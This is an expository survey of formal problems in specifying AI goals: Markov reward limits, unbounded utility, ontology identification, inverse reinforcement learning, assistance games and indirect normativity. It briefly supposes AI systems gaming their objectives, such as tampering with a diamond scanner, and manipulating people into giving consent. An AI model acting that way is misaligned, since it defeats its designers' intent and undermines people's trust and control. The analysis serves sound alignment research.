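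Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all others, because the reward for moving left from a square has to be the same whether the robot moves left or up everywhere else.

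A smaller version of the problem shows the contradiction. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, each with a red button and a green one, and must press a different colour in each room. Let R and G be the rewards for pressing red and green in the second room.

- "Red, then green" must beat "red, then red", so G must be greater than R.
- "Green, then red" must beat "green, then green", so R must be greater than G.

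No pair of numbers can satisfy both. The designer can fix this by adding the colour of the first button to the state, so that the reward in the second room can depend on it. She therefore has to decide what the state includes before she can know which goals her rewards can express. AIXI avoids this limit because its rewards may depend on the whole history, but then whoever supplies the rewards has to keep track of that history.

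For small, known environments, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. People don't choose their goals at random, so this doesn't show how often a real designer would have this problem. More importantly for a general AI, they also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. The designer may therefore need to know which environment the agent will be in, which a universal agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

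#### A fifth condition

Bowling and colleagues identified exactly what a Markov reward requires in addition to the four conditions. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same experience t in front of both. The strength of the preference between "t, then A" and "t, then B" must be γ(t) times the strength of the preference between A and B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. Preferences that meet all five conditions correspond to a reward r for which

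u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h. The two-button task breaks this condition. After red, green is better than red, and after green it is worse. Multiplying by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken a preference or remove it, but never reverse it.

In this theorem, the discount γ follows from the preferences. Hutter had to choose AIXI's discount separately because he had no complete set of preferences to derive it from. A designer who uses the theorem still makes that choice, because writing down complete preferences includes deciding how much the future matters.

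#### Budgets and risk

Some natural goals break the original four conditions, so no reward can express them, Markov or not. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy. Suppose its goal is to save as much time as possible while keeping its expected energy use within a budget, and it has three options:

| Option | Minutes saved | Energy use compared with the budget |
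|---|---|---|
| A, normal driving | 1 | Exactly on budget |
| B, fast driving | 3 | 1 unit over |
| C, slow driving | 0 | 1 unit under |

The taxi prefers A to B because B exceeds the budget. But a coin toss between B and C saves 1.5 minutes on average and stays exactly on budget, while a toss between A and C saves only half a minute. The taxi therefore prefers the toss that includes B, which violates independence.

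Replacing the budget with an exchange rate of p minutes per unit of energy cannot reproduce the original goal, whatever the value of p. The goal requires the taxi to prefer A, worth 1, to B, worth 3 − p, so p must be above 2. It also requires the taxi to prefer the toss between B and C, worth 1.5, to the toss between A and C, worth (1 + p)/2, so p must be below 2. The designer therefore has to change the goal or give up expected utility. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives have the same form as the original goal, because they set minimum requirements instead of a quantity to maximise.

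Dislike of risk can cause a different problem. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1, and its designer wants a high total but penalises variance. Always adding 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Adding whichever number the agent did not receive always gives 1. If the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the first number. Bowling and colleagues note that adding that number to the state solves the problem in this case. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also covers modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

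### Utility without an upper limit

The number of happy people and the length of a good life have no obvious upper limit, so a designer might write an unbounded utility function. Combined with a universal prior, such a function makes expected utility useless. For example, suppose hypothesis n has a weight of 1/2^n, and a certain action would yield a utility of 3^n if that hypothesis were true. Hypothesis n then adds (3/2)^n to the action's expected utility, and the sum over all hypotheses diverges.

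| n | Weight | Promised utility | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 27 | 3.38 | 7.13 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 59,049 | 57.7 | 170 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion | 3,325 | 9,973 |

Each hypothesis is half as likely as the one before but has three times the utility, so the total grows without limit. If a second action has a similar series, both actions have infinite expected utility and the agent can't rank them. If some of the hypotheses involve losses of the same size, the total may oscillate without converging.

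A utility function that grows more slowly, such as the logarithm of the number of happy people, would fix this particular series but not the general problem. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers agents that give every computable environment some probability and whose utility depends on what they perceive. It proves that if the utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the function has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. This happens because some short programs produce extraordinarily large numbers. An environment can use such a number to determine how much utility it delivers, and for infinitely many hypotheses, utility grows faster than probability falls.

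Experience doesn't help, because the theorem applies after any finite history, as long as the possible utilities from then on are still unbounded. This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which, as Bowling and colleagues state it, covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, while a universal prior always has infinitely many.

De Blanc lists four ways out:

- Make utility depend on something other than perceptions. His proof then no longer applies, but whether expected utility is finite depends on the function.
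- Use a utility function that no program can compute. One example is the Kolmogorov complexity of everything the agent perceives, which has no limit but still gives finite expected utilities.
- Consider fewer hypotheses, so that the agent rules out some computable worlds from the start.
- Put a limit on utility, which he suggests may be simplest.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already reached a similar result, that a computable utility function's expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded. AIXI meets this requirement if its rewards have a fixed maximum and its discounts have a finite sum.

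An upper limit on utility solves the mathematical problem, but the designer must then choose another number. Suppose utility is d/(d + K), where d is the amount of some good thing in tonnes and K is the amount at which utility reaches half its maximum. The agent can have a million tonnes for certain or a 1% chance of a trillion tonnes. If K is a million, the certain option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.01. If K is a trillion, the figures are about 0.000001 and 0.005. Changing K therefore reverses the agent's decision, and no theorem determines what K should be.

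### Histories that break off

A utility function over histories must also assign a value to histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter give one rule for when the probability not assigned to any continuation is interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, and another for when it is interpreted as ignorance of what comes next.

On the death reading, a history that breaks off is complete. The designer assigns it a utility, and the agent takes an ordinary average over finite and infinite histories. On the ignorance reading, the history goes on, but the hypothesis doesn't predict how. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so the agent considers every way of distributing it and uses the one with the lowest expected utility.

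The two rules can lead to different decisions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, percepts have a 50% chance of stopping before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has a weight of 1/2^t.

On the death reading, always taking action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Always taking action 2 has value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3, so action 1 is better. On the ignorance reading, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, because 1 is the smallest possible reward. Adding these assumed rewards raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3, so action 2 is better.

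The rules agree if the smallest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just like death. They can disagree again if rewards can be negative. On the death reading, an agent that can receive only negative rewards would prefer to die as soon as possible, since death stops them.

The ignorance rule has the technical advantage that, for a suitable class of utility functions, a program can produce ever better lower bounds on the value of a policy. This isn't generally possible with the death rule when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't in itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest one might instead look for a principled way to scale up the remaining probabilities.

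They also give a utility function that has no optimal policy. The agent can take action 1 or wait, and only the first use of action 1 gives any utility. At step t, that utility is 1 − 1/t, without discounting. Acting at step 2 gives 0.5, at step 10 it gives 0.9 and at step 100 it gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets no utility.

Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, in a different sense from the one in the utility theorem. As two histories agree for longer and longer, their utilities must get closer and closer together. They prove that an optimal policy then exists. The requirement excludes some goals that look reasonable, such as a utility of 1 if a machine never harms anyone and 0 if it ever does. However long the machine has gone without harming anyone, the next step could still take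 the utility from 1 to 0. Such a goal may still have an optimal policy, but the proof doesn't guarantee one.

### The diamond example

A utility function could meet all these conditions and still refer to nothing the agent can find. MIRI's diamond example isolates this problem by making everything else easy. The programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, an internet connection, and robotic factories and laboratories. The goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine may use any method to make the diamond and any source of carbon.

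The goal of making diamond doesn't involve human values, and chemists agree on what diamond is. The programmer still has to decide when to count the diamond and how to limit the utility. Once she has, the program must build a model of the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and carry out the plan that leads to the most diamond.

One attempt rewards AIXI for the reading on a diamond scanner. Tampering with the scanner might be far easier than making diamond, as with the box that scored answers about pictures.

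A second attempt is to count the diamond inside each of AIXI's hypotheses. These hypotheses are arbitrary programs, so one program might store a list of atoms with their positions, while another might store the same facts as values of a field, or in a compressed form with no separate entry for any atom. Nothing in a program's memory is labelled "carbon". A program might also leave out the inside of a mountain until someone digs there, yet predict exactly the same percepts as a program that simulates every rock. The agent can't use its evidence to choose between these two programs, but they contain different amounts of diamond.

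A third attempt is to allow only models written in terms of atoms and bonds. The programmer can then define diamond, because she knows which part of each model represents a carbon atom. But suppose the agent discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later that these are disturbances in quantum fields. If its hypotheses can describe only atoms and bonds, it can't abandon that model, and its predictions may get worse. If its hypotheses are more flexible, it might represent the new physics as an elaborate machine built out of old-style atoms. The utility function would still return a number, but it would be counting the imaginary carbon atoms in that machine.

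The agent needs a model with several levels, so that "carbon atom" keeps its meaning when the lower levels change. People seem to have such a model. MIRI describes them as starting at a middle level, with things like people and rocks, and later learning that these consist of atoms and that atoms have parts. They never have to be certain that they have found the lowest level. In 2015 nobody knew how to write a program that reasons this way, even with unlimited computing power, and MIRI concluded that known methods could not yet solve the diamond problem.

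Ontology identification therefore requires the agent to find carbon in its model and to find it again after the model changes.

### Translating the goal when the model changes

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to solve the second task. His example is close to a thermostat. An agent that believes in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything.

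His method starts with an old model, whose states have utilities, and a new model, whose states don't. It looks for a map φ (phi) that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over all old states o

To choose φ, the method also constructs a map in the opposite direction and tests how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. It translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and both models should also predict similar observations. The method adds up all the mismatches and adjusts the two maps to make the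 total as small as possible.

de Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the positions as follows:

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
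|---|---|
| 1, left end | 1, left end |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5, right end | 4, right end |

The right end of the longer corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect. If the original goal had been to stand in position 2, the new position 2 would get a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5. That seems a sensible answer to a question the original goal didn't settle, but it comes from a rule about matching predictions that someone had to choose.

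The method requires several other choices. De Blanc measures mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and gives equal weight to errors about movements and errors about observations. His search found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so the result also depends on how long the program searches and where it starts. The method assumes that both models have finitely many states and share the same time steps, sensors, and actions. De Blanc describes it as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

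A deeper problem is that the method preserves what matters for prediction, which may not be what matters to people. Suppose the agent's new model distinguishes natural diamond from an artificial material that looks and behaves almost the same. Matching the predictions might map both to the old model's concept of "diamond". A jeweller would probably object, but a drill-bit maker might not care. Neither model contains information about whether the programmer meant to include the artificial material.

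### Why a real-world goal may have to be learnt

De Blanc's method also depends on a starting model that a programmer understands well enough to attach utilities to its states. If an agent learns its model from experience, the programmer may never have had such a model. This suggests a general argument against writing real-world goals by hand:

1. A goal about the world has to refer to things in the agent's model of the world.
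2. A highly capable agent learns much of its model, so its programmer can't know in advance how the model will represent those things.
3. She therefore can't write the complete formula before the agent starts learning.
4. A formula that uses only percepts avoids this difficulty, because percepts stay the same when the model changes. But it rewards appearances, as the diamond scanner does.
5. So the agent has to learn what the goal refers to, and keep learning as its model changes.

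The argument is strong for an AI that builds its model from nothing, but it isn't a proof. A designer could restrict the agent to concepts that people understand, though this would make it somewhat less capable. A better translation method might also carry a hand-written goal from a simple model into a learned one. De Blanc imagined doing this for many possible models before switching the agent on. That would work only if the programmer's list of models included whatever the agent eventually discovers.

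The need for learning also doesn't show that learning will succeed. Suppose someone shows the agent a thousand objects and labels each one "diamond" or "not diamond". The labels fit the rule "carbon atoms with four bonds to other carbon atoms", but if the labeller never makes a mistake, they also fit the rule "whatever this person would label as diamond". The two rules give different answers once the agent can make a fake that fools the labeller. To favour the intended rule, the designer has to specify how the labels were produced and what they are evidence of, as well as providing the examples.

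## Defining the goal by a process instead of a formula

A designer who can't write a goal as a formula can instead define it as the result of a specified process. Similarly, a cook who doesn't know her guest's tastes might make whatever he usually orders in restaurants, or whatever he would pick if he had time to read the whole cookbook. Researchers have developed formal versions of both approaches. One infers people's values from their behaviour. The other defines the goal as what people would conclude after thinking under much better conditions than they have now.

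### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. A typical program starts with a candidate reward, computes how someone pursuing it would act, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the reward until the two match. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe similar methods in economics. The largest practical use they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

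Every such program needs a behavioural model, a rule that connects what people want with what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual noisy-choice model:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b)), summed over all available actions b

Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, including its later consequences. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best one.

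Suppose someone picks cake over salad on 7 evenings out of 10, and that 70% is her true long-run rate. The model then implies

β × (Q(cake) − Q(salad)) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Her choices fix only this product, so very different people could have made them.

| β | Q(cake) − Q(salad) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.1 | She chooses carefully and slightly prefers cake |
| 0.085 | 10 | She chooses carelessly and strongly prefers cake |
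| −0.85 | −1 | She prefers salad but tends to choose what she likes less |

All three rows predict cake on 70% of evenings, so watching a thousand more evenings wouldn't distinguish between them. The standard model excludes the last row only because it assumes β is positive.

The difference between the first two rows matters because people take more care over some choices than others, so β varies. If β were the same for everything she did, the difference would only change the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. Suppose she also walks to work instead of driving on 9 mornings out of 10, which gives a product of about 2.2. If β is the same as at dinner, she cares 2.6 times as much about walking as about cake. If β is five times as high for her commute, she cares only half as much about walking as about cake. An assistant that had to choose between her walk and her cake would need to know which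 is true.

### Why simplicity does not separate values from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It describes a person as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The paper also assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

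Even then, every possible reward fits the behaviour, because for any reward, some planner ignores it and returns the person's actual policy. If the AI can't rule out any reward, its worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss, whatever it does.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each reward and planner together, by the length of the shortest program that describes both. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

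- The person wants nothing, and her planner returns her actual policy whatever the reward is.
- At each moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- At each moment she wants to do anything except what she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of these three explanations consists of the policy plus a few short instructions. A sensible explanation would also have to specify how strong each of her biases is. If that took 20 more bits, an absurd explanation would be about a million times more probable under the simplicity prior.

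Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive values from behaviour despite a very long search.

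Their result about reversed values doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both parts of the correct explanation gives a new one, in which the person wants the opposite of what she really wants and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is at most slightly longer. An AI that accepted it would work against her on everything she cared about.

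These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as "put a minus sign in front" have short code. Someone could design a language that gives the correct explanation a one-bit code, but they would have to know the correct explanation first.

### How far modest assumptions go

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will suffice. The remaining disagreement is about how many of these assumptions an AI needs and whether anyone can write them down.

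One modest assumption is that people usually serve their goals better than chance would. This makes β positive and eliminates the reversed reward. It doesn't eliminate the second absurd explanation, in which the person wants to do exactly what she does, because a person like that would be perfectly rational and so would satisfy the assumption. Ruling that out takes a further assumption, for example that people care mainly about outcomes and not about actions.

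*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives examples of assumptions so familiar that people rarely state them. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is bad. Others cover how to resolve conflicts, such as a rule that moral values matter more than taste. The paper concludes that writing a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

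*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic because people's values are connected. If Miriam gets a flu shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. An AI could infer many values from a few in this way, including a normal dislike of large-scale catastrophes. This would shorten the list considerably. But each inference assumes that Miriam chooses sensible means to her ends, which behaviour alone can't establish.

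Designers can also build particular biases into the behavioural model. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), 50 people watched an agent who went to a donut shop more often than to a vegetarian cafe. A model that allowed for short-sighted planning put the probability at 59% that the agent really preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought it did. This shows that many people don't simply count visits, though the margin of error of 7 percentage points means it doesn't show that a majority of people would favour the cafe.

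The experiment used human judgement as the standard, which makes sense for choices about cafes and donuts. An AI that transformed society would create situations in which the intuitions people now share might be unreliable or diverge. A short list of assumptions that works for everyday choices could therefore fail in the situations where a designer most needs it.

### Rewards that fit one environment

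Even with a correct behavioural model, several rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a man has a cake in his fridge. He can open the door or walk away. Once it is open, he can eat the cake or close the door and leave. The discount factor is 0.9 per step.

Under reward 1, eating earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. Under reward 2, pulling the door earns 0.9, eating earns 0, and closing the door without eating loses 1.

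| What happens | Total under reward 1 | Total under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He walks away | 0 | 0 |
| He opens the fridge and eats the cake | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| He opens the fridge, closes it and leaves | 0 | 0 |
| He pulls once at a door that is stuck | 0 | 0.9 |

The first three rows cover everything that can happen in his own kitchen, so no behaviour there can distinguish between the two rewards. But a robot that learned reward 2 and then moved to a kitchen with a stuck door would keep pulling at it forever.

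Rawat and Rust give the general rule. Behaviour in one environment stays the same if we replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount, h is any function that assigns a number to each state, and E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h in the next state. In the kitchen, h is 1 when the fridge is open and 0 otherwise.

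Some ambiguity is unavoidable because there are more unknown rewards than behaviour can determine. Ten situations with three actions each have 30 rewards, but behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions add up to 1 in each situation. Economists often supply the 10 missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each situation. If they are wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make bad predictions about new situations.

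Observing the person in a second environment is a better remedy. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. In the example, an observer could jam the door and see whether the man keeps pulling. But the proof requires a known model of the person's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that no number of environments can remove the ambiguity they describe if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

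Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how much ambiguity each standard behavioural model leaves about the reward. This ambiguity causes no trouble if the AI uses the inferred reward in the same environment, but the reward may not transfer to a new one. They also found that a slight error about how much the person discounts the future, or about how the environment works, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

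People probably don't discount future rewards in the standard, exponential way. Many would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such an agent generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for it, so inverse reinforcement learning can be insufficient even in the original environment.

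### Assistance games

An AI that can't identify a person's reward could stay uncertain about it and ask. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over possible rewards and treats the human's actions as evidence.

Suppose a robot is considering throwing out an old chair. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner being glad, which is worth 10, and 0.4 to her being upset, which is worth −10.

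- If it throws out the chair without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it leaves the chair alone, the value is 0.
- If it asks and she always answers correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot therefore asks without a separate rule telling it to. But this depends on how reliable it thinks her answers are. If she answers wrongly with probability e, the expected value of asking is 6 − 10e, so the robot stops asking once e exceeds 0.4. A robot that accepted the reversed explanation of her behaviour would treat "no" as permission. The designer still has to supply the behavioural model and the prior over rewards.

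Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that the robot is uncertain only about which utility function the human has, and can't consider that she may not have one. This is a fair criticism of the basic game, because the designer has to assume, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that the human can compare every pair of outcomes. A more general game could drop this assumption, but it would then need another rule for what the robot should do when she can't compare two outcomes.

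### Defining the goal by idealised deliberation

People's behaviour reflects what they know and think now. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should pursue what people would want if they understood more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds one. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It acts where these predicted wishes agree and is more cautious where the predictions are uncertain or the wishes conflict. Yudkowsky suggested that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. The process is only a starting point, because the predicted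 wishes could include replacing it.

This describes an aim in ordinary language, and a programmer could not implement it without deciding what most of its phrases mean. In 2012, Paul Christiano tried to write a definition of the same general kind that was mathematically precise. His version of indirect normativity, Bostrom's term for defining a goal by a process, has three steps:

1. Record one person's brain in great detail. Use a simplicity prior over programs to define a model that predicts how the brain would respond to any input.
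2. Place this model in a simple virtual environment, with access to a computer of unlimited power.
3. Let the modelled person think for as long as necessary, perhaps with the help of other simulated people, and then output a utility function. This becomes the AI's goal.

The AI doesn't have to run this enormous calculation. It can reason about the likely result, just as a mathematician can make reasonable guesses about a calculation she can't finish. For example, long before it knew the details, it could be confident that the person would not choose a utility function that would be maximized by killing everyone. Christiano later said the proposal was not an adequate solution, although he thought it might be the first precisely stated goal that would not have terrible results if an AI pursued it.

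The first step has a weakness that Christiano himself explored. The shortest program that reproduces the brain recording could be a simulation of another universe instead of a model of the brain. The inhabitants of that universe could produce the same data in order to influence anyone who uses the prior, and then make the model's later answers serve their own purposes. This is a strange possibility, but a perfect fit to the recording doesn't rule it out.

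#### Leake's counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, which she developed from 2022, does without a brain recording. A person receives a computer file of random data, long enough to be unique, and some time later writes an answer file. The formal goal uses these two files to locate the person's thinking inside a model of the world:

1. Consider programs that could generate the whole world, with more weight for simpler ones.
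2. In each program, find the part that encodes the question file and the part that encodes the answer file.
3. Replace the random data with a real question, run the program forward and read the answer.

The result is a function that takes any question and returns the answer the person would have written. One answer can become part of the next question, which allows much longer deliberation. Ten thousand one-day intervals would add up to about 27 years of work, but the person would start each day with the same memories, plus any notes from the previous days. The final answer is a utility function.

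The interval happens before anyone switches on the AI, so the AI can't manipulate the original person. But the calculation has to identify the files inside programs that nobody designed to be readable. This is a version of the problem of finding diamond in a learned model. Leake's long random file makes this easier because few other things in the world could match it. The definition still has to specify what counts as a match and how to change the question without changing anything else.

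#### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

Vanessa Kosoy's proposals draw on both approaches. In 2022 she described PreDCA, a scheme she later renamed physicalist superimitation. The AI considers hypotheses about which programs the physical world is running. It looks among those programs for its precursors, which are agents that could have acted differently and so prevented the AI from existing. A filter removes any that are not the intended users. The AI then assigns the users a utility function and helps them pursue it.

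To choose that function, Kosoy compares the user's policy with random ones. Let F(U) be the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the user's, judged by the utility function U, and let K(U) be the length of the shortest program for U. The score is

Score(U) = −log₂ F(U) − K(U)

A utility function scores highly if it is simple and the user is exceptionally good at pursuing it. The following invented figures show how Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations score when the shortest description of the user's policy takes 3,000 bits and the random policies come from a simplicity prior.

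| What the user supposedly wants | −log₂ F(U) | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly simple goal that she pursues well | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| To do exactly what she does | About 3,000 | About 3,000 | About 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| The opposite of the simple goal | About 0 | About 100 | About −100 |

The sensible explanation easily scores best. The score relies on a normative assumption, roughly that people are good at pursuing goals that are not too complicated, so this doesn't refute the impossibility result. But it shows that one short assumption can rule out all of the most obvious absurdities. The assumption could still misrepresent people's values. If a subtle moral concern takes 50 bits to describe, it is included in the utility function only if adding it makes the user's behaviour look at least 50 bits more impressive. A systematic mistake could meet that standard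 more easily than an ideal she rarely lives up to.

### What the designer still chooses

Each of the four proposals leaves some decisions to its designer.

| Choice | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Leake | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose mind | Humanity as a whole | The person whose brain is recorded | The person who answers the file | Precursors that pass the filter |
| How to locate it | Not specified | The recording and a simplicity prior | The two files, a prior over worlds and a matching rule | A theory of which programs the world runs, and the filter |
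| How long it deliberates | Not specified | Until the person submits a utility function | The length of the interval and the rule for stopping | No deliberation, since the score selects the utility function |
| How to combine disagreements | Agreement between extrapolated wishes, with a threshold to choose | Left to the person | Left to the person | A bargaining rule or a set of weights |

Christiano and Leake seem to avoid the last choice by starting with one person, but they leave it to that person, so it matters a great deal whom the designer picks. This example shows how much can depend on the rule. Sixty people give option A a utility of 1 and option B a utility of 0.9, while forty others give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1.

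- A majority vote selects A, by 60 to 40.
- Adding up the utilities selects B, by 94 to 60.
- A rule that requires 80% agreement selects neither.

Adding people's utilities also requires a common scale, so someone has to decide how one person's units compare with another's. Thinking for longer may change what people want, but it doesn't settle how to compare their units unless they agree on it.

### Wei Dai's doubt about convergence

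All the proposals that use deliberation assume that more thinking leads to better conclusions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has contributed to decision theory, doubts that people's thinking would converge. He argues that people's views tend to diverge when they can't easily check their ideas with experiments or proofs, as has happened in politics and religion. Questions about what is ultimately valuable are also hard to check.

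If he is right, the length of the deliberation and the deliberator's starting mood could determine the outcome. A person might endorse one utility function after a simulated century and a very different one after two. Dai also points out that Christiano's virtual environment differs greatly from the conditions in which people have made philosophical progress. He thinks people may need a lot of outside help to notice their mistakes, and that nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to design that help. He expects the work to take many decades even after someone finds a promising approach.

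Political and religious disagreement is only partial evidence for this, because people in those disputes have different information, limited time and reasons to stay loyal to their group. The proposals are meant to remove such obstacles. But Dai's doubt also applies to careful specialists. He notes that researchers are still confused about what priors are and how to apply expected utility to bargaining, decades after the ideas were proposed.

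Deliberation might also be useful without convergence, because if every likely conclusion would produce a good future, it may not matter much which one the AI follows. Christiano's modest aim of avoiding terrible results needs only this weaker condition. Someone who wants the AI to find people's true values needs convergence, or else a reason to trust one line of thought over the others. Nobody can run these deliberations, so the designer has to judge in advance how much their conclusions would vary.

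### The specification trap

Spizzirri combines three claims to argue more broadly that no fixed statement of values is enough on its own to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous AI aligned. The argument covers inferred rewards, assistance games and written principles for trained models.

The first claim is that facts about what people do can't establish what an AI ought to do. Philosophers widely accept the logical point, which goes back to David Hume, that an "ought" conclusion requires an "ought" premise. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a formal counterpart for rewards. But the designer can supply the missing premise, for example "help people get what they would want on reflection". Spizzirri replies that the facts can't justify that premise either. This shows that the premise is an open choice, but not that every choice will fail.

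The second claim is that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no utility function can represent them completely. The inference is sound, since a utility function compares every pair of outcomes. The premise that these values have no common measure comes from Isaiah Berlin and remains contested. Even if Berlin was right, an AI could keep a list of options that are not clearly worse than any other. Spizzirri points out that it must still pick one, and regards an arbitrary pick as giving up the claim to alignment. That seems too strong, since a person choosing between two incomparable careers doesn't betray her values by taking either one.

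The third claim is that an advanced AI will change the world until any fixed statement of values no longer fits. Spizzirri's example is consent. An AI might learn to get explicit approval before it acts, and then become so good at building trust that people approve things they would otherwise have refused. The original definition of consent doesn't distinguish this approval from approval given freely. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that every fixed specification must fail this way.

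An indirect specification might avoid the third problem, because the procedure can stay fixed while its answers reflect new circumstances. For example, Leake's person could receive a question describing the new kind of consent. Spizzirri considers a related reply and objects that someone must still choose the procedure, and that deliberation in a world without AI may give different results from deliberation in a world that AI has transformed. Spizzirri is right that someone must choose the procedure. The results may also differ, but that doesn't establish which would be better.

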